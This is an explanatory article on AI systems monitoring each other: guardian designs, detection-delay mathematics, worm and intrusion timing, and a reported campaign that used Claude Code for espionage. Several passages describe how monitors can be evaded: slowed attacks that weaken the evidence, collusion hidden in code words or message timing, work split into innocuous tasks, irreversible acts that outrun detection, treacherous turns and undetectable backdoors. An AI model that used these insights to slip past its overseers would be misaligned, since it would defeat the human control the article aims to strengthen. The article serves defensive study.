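# Attack speed and response time when AI systems police each other

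## What it means for AI systems to police each other

Mutual AI oversight is an arrangement in which AI systems monitor one another and can restrain those that misbehave. Researchers and writers have proposed it as a way to govern large numbers of AI agents, because people read, think and react too slowly to follow so many fast systems. The arrangement depends on whether the monitoring systems deserve trust and whether they can notice an attack, decide what to do and act before the attack does its damage.

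### Agents and their human supervisors

An AI agent is an AI model that someone has given a goal, permissions and tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, a chatbot drafts an email for a person to send, while an agent with access to the mail account sends the email itself, reads the reply and perhaps pays the attached invoice.

Agents also hand work to each other. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes how a group of agents might produce a financial report. One agent takes the assignment, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth writes and runs code to find trends, and the first puts the pieces together. The person who asked for the report may never look at the exchanges between the agents. If an agent leaked a confidential filing, that person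 would struggle to work out which one did it, and a larger network makes this harder. Tomašev and colleagues think central oversight of many interacting agents may not be possible.

Speed is a separate problem from the number of agents. According to *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, from the Japanese organisation ALIGN (AI Alignment Network), a cascade of agent errors can reach 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice after ten minutes and can act only after thirty. The paper gives no source for these figures, so they are better treated as an illustration than as a measurement. Its real-world example is Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, which opened at the end of January 2026 and had tens of thousands of agents within a week. Some attackers there used prompt injection, planting text that an agent will read and obey as an instruction. Others manipulated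 reputations or exploited weaknesses in the site's database. The operators kept falling behind, but over days, so Moltbook is decent evidence that a small staff loses track of a large number of agents and weak evidence about attacks that finish in seconds.

Under mutual oversight, the supervisor's job passes to guardians, which are AI systems that monitor other AI systems or enforce limits on them. A guardian reads records of what an agent does (the tools it uses, the messages it sends, the computing power it consumes) and looks for departures from normal behaviour. It might restrain an agent by slowing it down, cutting its connections or shutting it off. Some designs use specialised guardians, while in others every agent watches its neighbours. Either way, a guardian needs permission to act on its own, because if it can only report to a human, the response will be as slow as the human's.

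### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is much older than today's agents. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the science-fiction writer David Brin argued that people could use what he calls reciprocal accountability to handle most of the foreseeable problems with AI, as they already do with oppression and error among themselves. He wanted many different kinds of artificial mind to compete under fair rules and expose each other's mistakes. The Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, a commentary that quotes Brin, traces the idea further back, to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book of the same name.

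In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) describes what the scheme would need. The most powerful AIs must be separate individuals, because systems controlled by one company or government can't be rivals. They need a reward for informing on each other, and Brin suggests memory and processor space. Those that grow while behaving well should be allowed to reproduce by splitting into smaller entities, so that none becomes too large for the others to compete with. Brin calls this last part tricky. He also accepts a reader's warning that the scheme invites an arms race unless it has rules and referees, and he assumes that some AIs will cheat. He made the case again in January 2026 in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, using rival lawyers, businesses, philosophers and scientists as models.

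All of those models are slow. A court may take years to punish a fraud, and a scientific field may take longer to discard a false result. They work mainly by deterrence, because people who expect to answer for misconduct later tend to behave, and society usually survives the delay. This kind of accountability would not stop an AI system that could do irreparable damage in an afternoon and did not care what happened to it afterwards, so somebody would have to interrupt it.

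*Friendlier AI through politics*, a reply to Brin, raises another objection. It argues that Brin's rival minds compete politely and never use force on each other, so whoever built them must already have solved the problem of making AI safe. This is a good objection to Brin's version. It is weaker against a version in which guardians can overpower an agent that breaks the rules, though even then most of the guardians must be trustworthy. In *The Problem Posed by Social AI*, the economist Arnold Kling imagines such a police force, with "CopBots" that hunt "CriminalBots". He expects a race in which each side must keep improving just to keep up with the other.

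### The immune-system argument

The fullest recent case comes from Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo and a director of ALIGN, who published the essay *Does an AI Society Need an Immune System?* in February 2026. His model is the body's immune system. Most of the germs it meets are new to it, and it cannot predict the next one. It recognises something foreign, contains it and responds faster the next time. It fails fairly often, but people are far better off with it.

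The argument rests on two claims. The first is that an AI monitor runs on the same kind of hardware as the agent it watches, so it does not need ten minutes to notice something that took ten seconds. This is plausible, but it shows only that an AI monitor could be fast enough. A monitor that has to read a long record and reason about it may still be slower than the agent that wrote the record.

The second claim is that many monitors are harder to fool than one. Suppose a disguise gets past any single monitor one time in ten. If three monitors fail independently, it gets past all three only one time in a thousand. If they share a blind spot, it can get past all three one time in ten, as often as it would get past one. Yamakawa likewise says that the difficulty multiplies only to the extent that the monitors detect independently. Kling, discussing a different issue, remarks that today's models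 all work with largely the same data, which is a reason to doubt that their detection is independent. Experiments can measure how far they share blind spots.

The analogy with the body is weakest on whom the guardians serve. An immune system protects one organism, but a network of guardians needs a standard of misbehaviour. ALIGN does not want people to impose that standard. It hopes that standards will emerge from the interaction of AI systems, which share an interest in a stable society, but admits there is no guarantee that people would find the result acceptable. This leaves a large question open in a system built to act before anyone can object. Ann Skeet, an ethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI Systems Police Themselves?*, says that some person, and the company that person works for, will ultimately be responsible for what AI systems get wrong. Guardians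 do not change that, and a company that has to answer for them may not want to let them act alone.

### The AI Immune System proposal

ALIGN's *AI Immune System (AIS)* turns the argument into a design with four layers. Simple sensors at the edge of the network monitor each agent's activity logs and use of resources. They pass anything odd to local guardians, which combine the signals and can immediately isolate or throttle a process. Threats that need a wider view go up to regional hubs, where many computers vote on what to do under a protocol that lets them agree even if an attacker controls some of them. A global layer collects attack patterns from everywhere and updates the rules. In ALIGN's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa worries in particular about an "agent chain reaction", in which exchanges among agents set off a cascade that nobody foresaw.

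The system is designed to complete a response within 15 to 30 seconds, including 1 to 3 seconds for the vote in a regional hub. The first practical test that ALIGN has announced, the Detection Challenge, covers only the edge sensors. Participants look for collusion in logs of conversations between AI agents that assess insurance claims. In the early cases, two agents openly agree to inflate a claim and share the proceeds. In later ones, agents hide the agreement in code words or in the timing of messages. A good result would show that monitors can recognise collusion in a log, but not how long they take on live traffic or whether thousands of computers can agree in three seconds.

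Even if achieved, a response time of 15 to 30 seconds may not be quick enough. ALIGN describes a cascade that reaches 50 systems in tens of seconds, and elsewhere mentions hundreds of systems in seconds. The response would arrive at about the time the cascade reaches its fiftieth system in the first case, and well after the hundredth in the second. People also stay involved for longer than the headline figure suggests. Under the published timetable, humans make every decision until 2027 and remain involved in unfamiliar cases until 2032, with nearly full autonomy only after that. As a threat becomes more severe, the escalation rules move from dialogue through restriction and isolation to human judgement, which is the slowest step. There are good reasons to involve a person in the most severe cases, but the promised response time may not apply to them.

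### Yampolskiy's objection and the reply

Both the essay and the design respond to *On monitorability of AI* (2024), in which Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI. He uses "monitor" to mean foreseeing what a system will become able to do, and what harm may follow, early enough to prevent it. He gives many reasons why this is impossible. New abilities appear that nobody thought to test for. An AI may cooperate until it is strong enough to stop, which is known as the treacherous turn. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, so well that even an inspector with the model's full code cannot find it.

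Several of his reasons are about time. Humans react far more slowly than computers. Some events, such as sudden crashes in financial markets, happen too fast for people and possibly for other AI systems. If one AI runs much faster than another, the slower one cannot usefully monitor it.

ALIGN replies in two steps. The first is to replace the human monitor with an AI, which answers every argument that depends on humans being slow. ALIGN also says at one point that Yampolskiy's results assume a human monitor. That is wrong for the Yampolskiy paper discussed here, which explicitly states that its conclusion also holds for AI monitors. ALIGN later concedes this.

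The second step is better. ALIGN's design still tries to predict trouble, but it relies mainly on detecting bad behaviour once it has begun. A guardian that catches the first hostile act does not need to foresee the treacherous turn, and a backdoor that no inspection can find may still become visible when someone triggers it. Yampolskiy's proof-style arguments do not rule this out. He lists AI systems that monitor one another among the measures that could partly help, so the two sides are closer on this point than they first appear.

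Yampolskiy and Yamakawa differ more over the guardians themselves. Yampolskiy argues that advanced agents can monitor simpler ones but not the reverse, so guardians must become more capable as agents do, until people can no longer control the guardians. Yamakawa answers that no single guardian has to be smarter than the agent it watches, because the guardians' strength comes from working as a network, and that the other guardians would notice if one began to misbehave. Nobody has tested whether a network of weaker monitors can contain a much stronger agent. The answer probably depends on the attack, since stealing a large file leaves traces that a simple monitor can spot, while a subtle fraud may leave none that it would recognize.

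Relying on detection, however, gives the attacker a head start. A guardian that foresees an attack can prepare in advance, but if prediction fails, it can begin only after the attacker has begun, and the attacker can keep acting while it responds.

### From attack to containment

Suppose an agent has permission to pay a company's suppliers, and an outsider plants an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to send the money to a different account. The attack begins when the agent starts to follow that instruction. A guardian notices a payment to an account it has never seen and raises an alarm. Something then has to judge whether the alarm is correct, because suppliers do change banks and freezing a legitimate payment also does harm. If the design requires several guardians to agree before any of them may intervene, they have to consult each other. Finally, one of them withdraws the agent's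 permission to pay. The attack succeeds if the bank completes the transfer before then and the company cannot get the money back.

Three lengths of time describe this race.

- **Time to harm** runs from the start of an attack until it causes the damage that the oversight exists to prevent. Some papers call it "escape time". Here it ends when the transfer becomes final.
- **Detection delay** runs from the start of the misbehaviour until a monitor raises an alarm.
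- **Reaction time** runs from the alarm until a countermeasure takes effect. It includes the judging and the agreeing as well as the act of stopping the agent.

The guardians succeed if detection delay and reaction time add up to less than the time to harm. ALIGN's sketch of human oversight has a detection delay of ten minutes and a reaction time of another twenty, while its own design allows 15 to 30 seconds in total. Voting takes at most three of those seconds, which leaves 12 to 29 for noticing, judging and stopping the attack, so faster voting would save little time.

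The time to harm depends on how fast the attacker moves and on which harm the guardians are meant to prevent. An attack that spreads from one computer to the next has no single moment of success, so guardians that stop it late still protect the computers it has not reached. But when an agent posts a password on the public internet, the harm may be complete with the first post, and shutting the agent down a second later does not make the password secret again.

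## The timing condition a guardian has to meet

People who guard buildings already compare attack time with response time. A training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory assumes that guards need 100 seconds to respond, then counts backwards from the intruder's escape: 10 seconds to get out over the fence, 30 seconds to cross the ground in front of it, and so on until the total reaches 100. An alarm after that point comes too late, however good the sensor. Winn Schwartau, who writes about computer security, does a similar calculation for a jeweller's shop. A sensor detects the breaking window within a second, but the call, the police's assessment and the drive take at least two minutes, so the robbers plan on having two minutes.

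In the shop, nearly all the time goes on the reaction. A guardian that watches AI agents may have the opposite problem. It might withdraw an agent's permissions in a fraction of a second, but the start of an attack is rarely as obvious as breaking glass. One odd trade or unusual file access is usually innocent, so the guardian has to collect evidence over several observations, which takes time even if it processes each one instantly. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate how much time in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper. Both are economists at the US Federal Reserve but don't write on its behalf.

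### Safety margin and drift

Nagaraj and Lee describe an agent by two or three numbers that measure how risky its behaviour is at the moment. For a trading agent, one of these might be leverage, the extent to which it trades with borrowed money. Each number has a limit that the agent must not cross, and the distance between the normal value and the limit is the safety margin. An attack pushes the number towards the limit at a steady speed, the drift. This gives

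time to harm = safety margin ÷ speed of drift.

Detection delay and reaction time must total well under the time to harm. The risk numbers fluctuate at random, as a trading position does daily, so some attacks reach the limit early. Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, an attack that runs unopposed for exactly the time to harm has a better than even chance of having crossed the limit by then. The detection delay is also an average, so the guardian will sometimes be slower. Random fluctuation can carry even a well-behaved agent over the limit. No guardian can reduce that risk, so the operator has to widen the margin or make the agent's fluctuations smaller.

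Steady drift is a reasonable model for a position that creeps towards a limit, but a poor one for an attack that copies itself, because exponential spread uses up the second half of a margin much faster than the first.

### Where the detection delay comes from

Suppose the guardian checks on the agent at regular intervals and sees nothing in between, as a bank's risk software does when it recalculates on a cycle. The average detection delay is then

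D = Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α) / K)

where ln is the natural logarithm and

- Δ is the sampling interval, the time from one look to the next;
- α is the false-alarm level, the average number of false alarms per look when nothing is wrong, so that α = 0.001 means one false alarm in every 1,000 looks;
- K is the information per look, the average strength of the evidence that a single look provides once an attack is under way.

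The formula comes from the following procedure. At each look, the guardian calculates how much more likely its reading would be during an attack than during normal operation. It takes the natural logarithm of that ratio so that it can add up the evidence from successive looks. A reading twice as likely during an attack adds 0.69 to the total, and one half as likely subtracts 0.69. The total never goes below zero, and the guardian raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

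While the agent behaves normally, the average look subtracts, so the total stays near zero. Once an attack begins, the average look adds K. The only remaining question is where to put the threshold. In normal operation, chance produces evidence that favours an attack by a factor of 1,000 no more than about once in 1,000 tries. A guardian that may raise one false alarm per 1,000 looks can therefore set its threshold at ln(1,000), or about 6.9, and in general at ln(1/α). Climbing to that height in steps of K takes about ln(1/α)/K looks, and each look takes Δ. The extra half interval is there because an attack starts, on average, midway between two looks. (Strictly speaking this counts one interval too many, since the look that ends the wait is also the first to supply evidence. The formula is an approximation and the difference rarely matters.)

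K is the least intuitive of the three quantities. If the guardian's readings follow a bell curve and the attack shifts their average by d standard deviations, K equals d²/2. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a shift of about 0.63 standard deviations, a signal so faint that nearly four in ten of the guardian's readings during the attack would still suggest innocence.

The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the procedure in 1954 for quality control, where the change to detect might be a machine that has started to turn out bad parts. It is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, showed that when false alarms are rare, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a meaningfully shorter average delay in the worst case. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that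 Page's rule is optimal in a precise sense even without the restriction to rare false alarms.

This limits how much intelligence can help an AI guardian. A smarter guardian may get more information from each reading, which raises K. But once K and the false-alarm level are fixed, no better way of combining the evidence will avoid the wait. The proofs assume that the guardian knows what normal and hostile readings look like, but an attacker will not usually supply examples. Nagaraj and Lee allow for this by letting the attacker choose the kind of misbehaviour, within limits, and using the lowest K that results.

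### Why fewer false alarms cost time

A guardian can always detect attacks sooner by lowering its threshold, but then it stops more innocent agents. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) give an example in which the average of a noisy series shifts after 500 readings by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to see on a graph. With the threshold at 2, Page's procedure raises the alarm 60 readings after the change. With the threshold at 1, it would detect such a change much sooner, but in this series it raises a false alarm at reading 112. They also point out that 60 readings take two months at one reading a day and one second at 60 readings a second.

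Reducing false alarms adds less delay than one might expect, because the delay depends on the logarithm of α. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/K looks. With K = 0.2, that is between 11 and 12 looks, whether the starting rate is one false alarm in a hundred looks or one in a million.

Operators will need that trade-off, because a false-alarm level that sounds strict can be useless in practice. A guardian that checks a single agent ten times a second with α = 0.001 raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Reducing that to one a day increases the average detection delay from 3.5 seconds to 6.9, and reducing it to one a year increases the delay to 9.8 seconds. Even at one a year per agent, a company with 10,000 agents would have about 27 false alarms a day, and if the guardians act on their own, each false alarm halts an agent that was doing its job.

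### The trading example

Nagaraj and Lee apply the condition to a trading agent whose leverage has begun to creep upwards. The safety margin is 2 units and the drift is 0.1 units per second, so the time to harm is 20 seconds. The guardian looks every 0.1 seconds, with α = 0.001 and K = 0.2, and needs 0.05 seconds to react. Its detection delay is

0.1 × (0.5 + 6.9/0.2) ≈ 3.5 seconds.

The guardian stops the drift after about 3.55 seconds, when the agent has used less than a fifth of its margin. If the same guardian checks only every 30 seconds, the delay grows to about 17.5 minutes and the attack succeeds long before the alarm.

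A guardian that checks every 30 seconds can't stop a 20-second attack. Checking once a second is also too slow, because the guardian needs about 35 checks and gets only 20 before the harm is done. The longest interval that works is about 0.57 seconds. ALIGN's target response time of 15 to 30 seconds would be fast enough for this attack at the low end of the range but too slow at the high end.

These formulas also imply that an attacker can gain by slowing down. Halving the drift doubles the time to harm. But if the guardian's signal weakens in proportion, K falls to a quarter, because it depends on the square of the shift, and the guardian needs four times as many looks. At a sixth of the original speed, the leverage reaches its limit after 120 seconds, while the guardian needs about 124 seconds on average to notice. The attacker can slow down only so far, because the model also includes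 a force that pulls the agent back towards normal behaviour, and a weak enough push never reaches the limit. Still, a two-minute attack leaves little time for a person to catch what the guardian missed.

All of these parameters are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee did not measure them on a real trading system, and they call calibration the central open problem. Their second example, a coding agent, has a detection delay of about 46 seconds and a time to harm of 100 seconds, also based on invented values. They checked the formula against simulations. The rate at which the delay grew with the threshold was within 2.1 percent of the prediction, but the delay itself was off by about 14 percent. The simulations use the same model as the formula, so they support the mathematics but are not evidence about real agents.

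### How much a look is worth in practice

K is the weakest point in any application of the formula. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested how close real detectors come to the theoretical delay on a different problem, noticing when a language model begins to make things up. The detectors took 33 measurements for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Itkin estimated K for these measurements at about 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens at α = 0.01. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

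Most of the gap arose because the detector used less than a quarter of the estimated information in the measurements. The gap may be a different size for detecting attacks than for detecting hallucinations. But if the guardian in the trading example were also eight to ten times slower than its theoretical speed, it would take 30 to 35 seconds instead of 3.5 and would lose to the attacker.

Missed cases are also a problem when monitoring agents. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replays recordings of tool-using agents through monitors of this type, which permanently revoke an agent's permission once the evidence crosses a threshold. One monitor caught the attack in 31 of 48 recordings, after an average of 2.68 tasks, and raised no false alarms in 48 recordings without an attack. The average makes the monitor look faster than it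 is because it leaves out the other 17 attacks, which the monitor had not caught when the recordings ended after four tasks. Short bursts of misbehaviour can distort the average in the same way, since they may do their damage and stop before the guardian has enough evidence.

For some attacks K is zero and the delay is infinite. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of guardians that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agent switches from a scratch copy to the main code but makes the same number of deletions, the guardians' measurements need not change. Adding more guardians of the same kind, or faster ones, would not help, but adding one that records the targets would.

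What the guardian measures also matters once it starts to intervene. If it watches the agent's actual leverage while holding that leverage down, the intervention hides the attack. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend watching what the agent attempts, such as the orders it drafts, because the attempts remain visible even when the guardian blocks them.

Having several guardians can shorten the delay. If their errors are independent, ten guardians that each check once a second provide as much evidence as one that checks ten times a second. Correlated errors limit the gain. Spacing the checks evenly shortens the longest period in which no guardian is checking, though it does little for the average delay. A little randomness in the schedule makes it harder for an attacker to aim for the gaps.

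### Irreversible acts that take no time

So far the agent has drifted towards a limit, and a guardian that stops it halfway has prevented the harm. A completed payment or a published secret offers no halfway point. Nagaraj and Lee model such an irreversible act as an event with no duration, which happens at random at some average rate. If that rate is λ, the chance of at least one such act within a period T is

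1 − e^(−λT).

This expression does not contain Δ, α, K or the reaction time. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that adding guardians, changing the threshold or the schedule of looks, or granting more authority to intervene cannot lower the probability. The timing condition gives the same result. The time to harm is zero and the detection delay and reaction time add up to more than zero, so the guardian always acts too late.

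In their trading example, such acts happen about once a week on average, so the chance of one on any given day is 13 percent. For the coding agent, they happen about once a day on average, and the daily chance is 63 percent. These rates are illustrative too, and no firm would tolerate them. In this model, the only way to reduce the probability is to lower λ before the agent starts work, by removing the agent's access to the dangerous action. Nagaraj and Lee think this explains why trading firms enforce a hard limit on order size at the gateway, before an order reaches the market, rather than relying on software to detect oversized trades afterwards.

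### Can guardians change how often such acts happen?

The impossibility result depends on one assumption, which Nagaraj and Lee state openly: the rate of irreversible acts depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and nothing the guardians do while the agent runs can change it. Taken literally, this is false, because an agent that a guardian shuts down at noon makes no payments that afternoon.

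Nagaraj and Lee anticipate the objection and reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the act, and that the guardian detects the act only when it happens. This is correct if the act is the first sign of trouble, but a guardian can also halt an agent because of something it did earlier. The agent that received a forged invoice might search the supplier database, edit a bank account number and send a small test payment before it sends the large one. A guardian that halts the agent when it edits the account number prevents the large payment, even without having predicted it.

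Speed now matters a great deal, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that an honest agent never commits the irreversible act, that a hijacked one commits it at a random moment, on average 20 seconds after the hijacking, and that the hijacking leaves traces as faint as those in the trading example. If the guardian shuts the agent down after 3.55 seconds, there is about a 16 percent chance that the act has already happened. A guardian that checks every 0.01 seconds needs only 0.4 seconds in total, which reduces the chance to 2 percent. If it checks every 30 seconds, the act is practically certain to happen before the shutdown. Some risk remains as long as the guardian needs any time at all.

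The result is therefore best read as applying to attacks without warning signs, in which the first hostile step is also the irreversible one. It holds for those attacks almost by definition. When an attack requires visible preparation, guardians can lower the risk by an amount that depends on how long the preparation takes and how much of it they can see. The result also stops applying if the act itself takes time. Nagaraj and Lee accept that a confirmation step or a settlement delay gives guardians a chance to intervene, though they classify deliberately lengthening an act as prevention, because somebody has to build in the delay beforehand.

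Guardians might also push the rate up. In a later chapter of the same paper, Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks that guardians can detect and irreversible ones that they cannot. Better detection makes the first kind less rewarding, so the attacker moves effort to the second. If both kinds are equally rewarding at first and harm grows with the square root of effort, then cutting the reward for a given effort on detectable attacks by 63 percent raises the share of effort spent on undetectable ones from 50 to 88 percent. Total harm falls by about a quarter, but irreversible harm rises by about a third.

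Whether that happens in practice depends on the attacker. Someone who wants money may give up or pick an easier victim when detection improves, in which case the total effort is not fixed. Someone set on doing damage is more likely to behave as the model assumes. The model also assumes that the undetectable, irreversible route stays open. If an operator closes it, the attacker is left with only the attacks that guardians have a chance to stop.

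## How fast attacks move and spread

The 20-second time to harm in Nagaraj and Lee's trading example is hypothetical. Reported times for real attacks range from seconds to months, partly because people measure different things. A program may complete a single action in milliseconds during a campaign that lasts weeks. For attacks that copy themselves, some of the best data come from a computer worm that spread across the internet in 2003.

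### A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that already had a patch. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) used internet traffic to reconstruct how it spread. Slammer infected at least 75,000 computers and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At first the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same team's technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Code Red, a worm that infected about 359,000 computers in 2001, took 37 minutes to double its number of infections.

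Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same doubling time. Early on, each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 random internet addresses a second. Of the 4.3 billion possible addresses, at least 75,000 belonged to a vulnerable computer, so a copy found a new victim about every 14 seconds. Because each new victim also spread the worm, the number of infected computers would double about every 10 seconds.

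Slammer carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre. Network administrators reacted quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic. Blocking it relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable computer long before. Moore and colleagues add that a quieter worm could have gone dormant after ten minutes. People might then have needed hours or days to identify the attack.

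### How much time a doubling time leaves

For an attack that spreads by copying itself, the time to harm depends on how many infections the defenders can tolerate:

time available = doubling time × log₂(tolerable infections ÷ present infections).

The logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. Suppose 750 infected computers, one percent of Slammer's total, would be tolerable. Going from one infected computer to 750 takes about 9.6 doublings, so the guardians have 81 seconds to detect the attack and react. If they raise the alarm only when ten computers are infected, they have 53 seconds left to react, and at a hundred they have 25.

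Tolerating ten times as many victims adds only 28 seconds, whatever the starting number. If the number of victims takes twice as long to double, for instance because the network is divided into separate parts, all of these figures double.

The formula assumes that growth stays exponential, but the 8.5-second doubling fits only roughly the first 40 seconds, according to the slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*. After that, the copies increasingly competed for bandwidth, and their combined scanning rate peaked in about three minutes. Growth also slows as uninfected targets become scarce. The formula therefore underestimates how much time defenders have in the later stages, which is the safer direction for an error. But a worm that finds several victims early by chance stays ahead of the average, so a defence designed for the average outbreak will regularly be late.

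### How soon and how widely containment must act

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated a worm like Code Red spreading among 360,000 vulnerable computers to find out what it would take to contain it. They varied the response time, which included both detection and reaction. They considered the worm contained if, in 95 of 100 runs, it had infected no more than one percent of the computers after a day.

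How fast the defence had to be depended on what it did. If it blocked infected computers one at a time, it had to respond within 20 minutes. If it blocked all traffic that carried the worm's recognisable content, it could take up to two hours, because one detection then protected everybody at once. (The simulated worm was faster than the real Code Red. Its settings imply a doubling time of about 14 minutes.)

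The 20-minute limit is the average time an infected computer in the simulation took to find its next victim. If the defence isolates each computer sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. For a worm as fast as Slammer, the limit would be about 12 seconds. ALIGN's planned response time of 15 to 30 seconds would therefore be too slow if the guardians isolated computers one by one. If their first detection triggered a block on the worm everywhere, a 30-second response would stop it at about a dozen computers.

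Blocking a worm by its content works only if some of that content stays the same from copy to copy. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm that changes its content with every copy could force defenders to go back to blocking computers individually.

Even content filtering, the better method, had to start within about two minutes when the simulated worm searched for victims a hundred times as fast as Code Red. That worm would have spread at roughly Slammer's pace, and the doubling-time formula gives a similar limit of 109 seconds to hold Slammer to 7,500 computers.

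All of these limits assume that every computer takes part in the defence. In a more realistic simulation, only the 100 largest network operators filtered traffic, which covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks. Even when the response took less than a second, a worm searching ten times as fast as Code Red infected at least 18 percent of the vulnerable computers by spreading over the remaining 0.3 percent of paths. Filtering at the edge of half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, could not prevent even Code Red from infecting more than ten percent of the vulnerable computers.

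The same problem could affect mutual oversight. Faster guardians cannot make up for leaving a small group of agents unwatched if those agents can still reach the others. A few guardians on the busiest connections may do more good than thousands at the edges of the network.

### Intrusions into company networks

Most intruders want particular data or control of particular systems, so the number of infected computers is a poor measure of their progress. Security companies often measure breakout time instead, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another in the same network. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells protection against such intrusions, puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes. It describes this as 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and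 in one intrusion the intruder began stealing data within four minutes of entry.

ALIGN sketches human oversight in which a person notices an attack after ten minutes and acts after thirty. That person would act a minute after the average intruder had moved on. A guardian that responds in 15 to 30 seconds would have plenty of time against the average intruder but almost none against the fastest. If a single successful theft would be a disaster, the fastest attacks matter more than the average one.

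Some criminal groups specialise in getting into networks and then hand over their access to a second group, which may install ransomware. The median time between entry and hand-off, a widely quoted figure, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, writes Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's security firm Mandiant. It fell mainly because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The second group's hands-on activity can begin much later than the hand-off. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) describes a case in which it began about 70 minutes after the infection.

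Attackers also exploit newly found flaws sooner than they used to. According to Help Net Security, the average time to exploitation was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation begins before the software's maker has released a patch. A guardian therefore can't wait for a published description of the flaw. It has to recognise the attack from the intruder's behaviour, which is usually weaker evidence than a known signature.

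Other intruders move slowly. The median time an intruder spent in a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. Kutscher attributes the rise to attackers getting better at evading defences. Fast criminals and patient spies call for different guardians, because responding within seconds of an alarm helps little if the alarm comes four months after a spy got in.

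AI did not cause most of this. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and system failures. By November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was warning about attacks that use AI agents. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) describes these attacks as faster but not novel. This helps guardians somewhat, because they can learn to recognise familiar techniques in advance, but the speed leaves them less time to do so during an attack.

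### The Claude-assisted espionage campaign

One campaign shows how much the speed of single actions can differ from the speed of the whole attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for hacking. The group chose about 30 organisations as targets and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

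At the attack's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day.) No human hacker could keep up with that, but the overall campaign moved much more slowly. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, with five to twenty minutes of human review. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. They also had to check Claude's results, since it sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

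A guardian in a victim's network might therefore have had hours to detect the attack. If its evidence was as faint as in the trading example, a guardian that checked only once a minute would still have raised the alarm after about 35 minutes on average. Getting even that much evidence was the harder problem, because the attackers divided their work into small tasks that each looked legitimate. A guardian that judged each task separately might have learned almost nothing from any of them.

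In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the campaign from its sustained activity. It made the campaign public on 13 November but gave no starting date, so the detection delay is unknown. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims. Some accounts lost access early, so the reaction time for those was shorter than ten days. But an account that kept access for even one of those days had time for several of Claude's working phases.

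### How misbehaviour spreads between agents

An agent that receives messages or files from other agents can also pick up bad behaviour from them. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, a study from the Chinese technology company Tencent, model this as a branching process, which epidemiologists use for the early stage of an outbreak. One agent starts to misbehave and passes its plan to others. Some of them adopt the plan and pass it on in turn. The average number of agents that each infected agent infects is the reproduction number:

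R = contacts × adoption probability.

Here "contacts" means the number of agents an infected agent reaches before it corrects itself or is isolated. If it reaches two others and each has a 30 percent chance of adopting the plan, R is 0.6. When R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the last, and one case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, or 2.5 in this example. When R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out by chance, but it can also grow until it runs out of susceptible agents.

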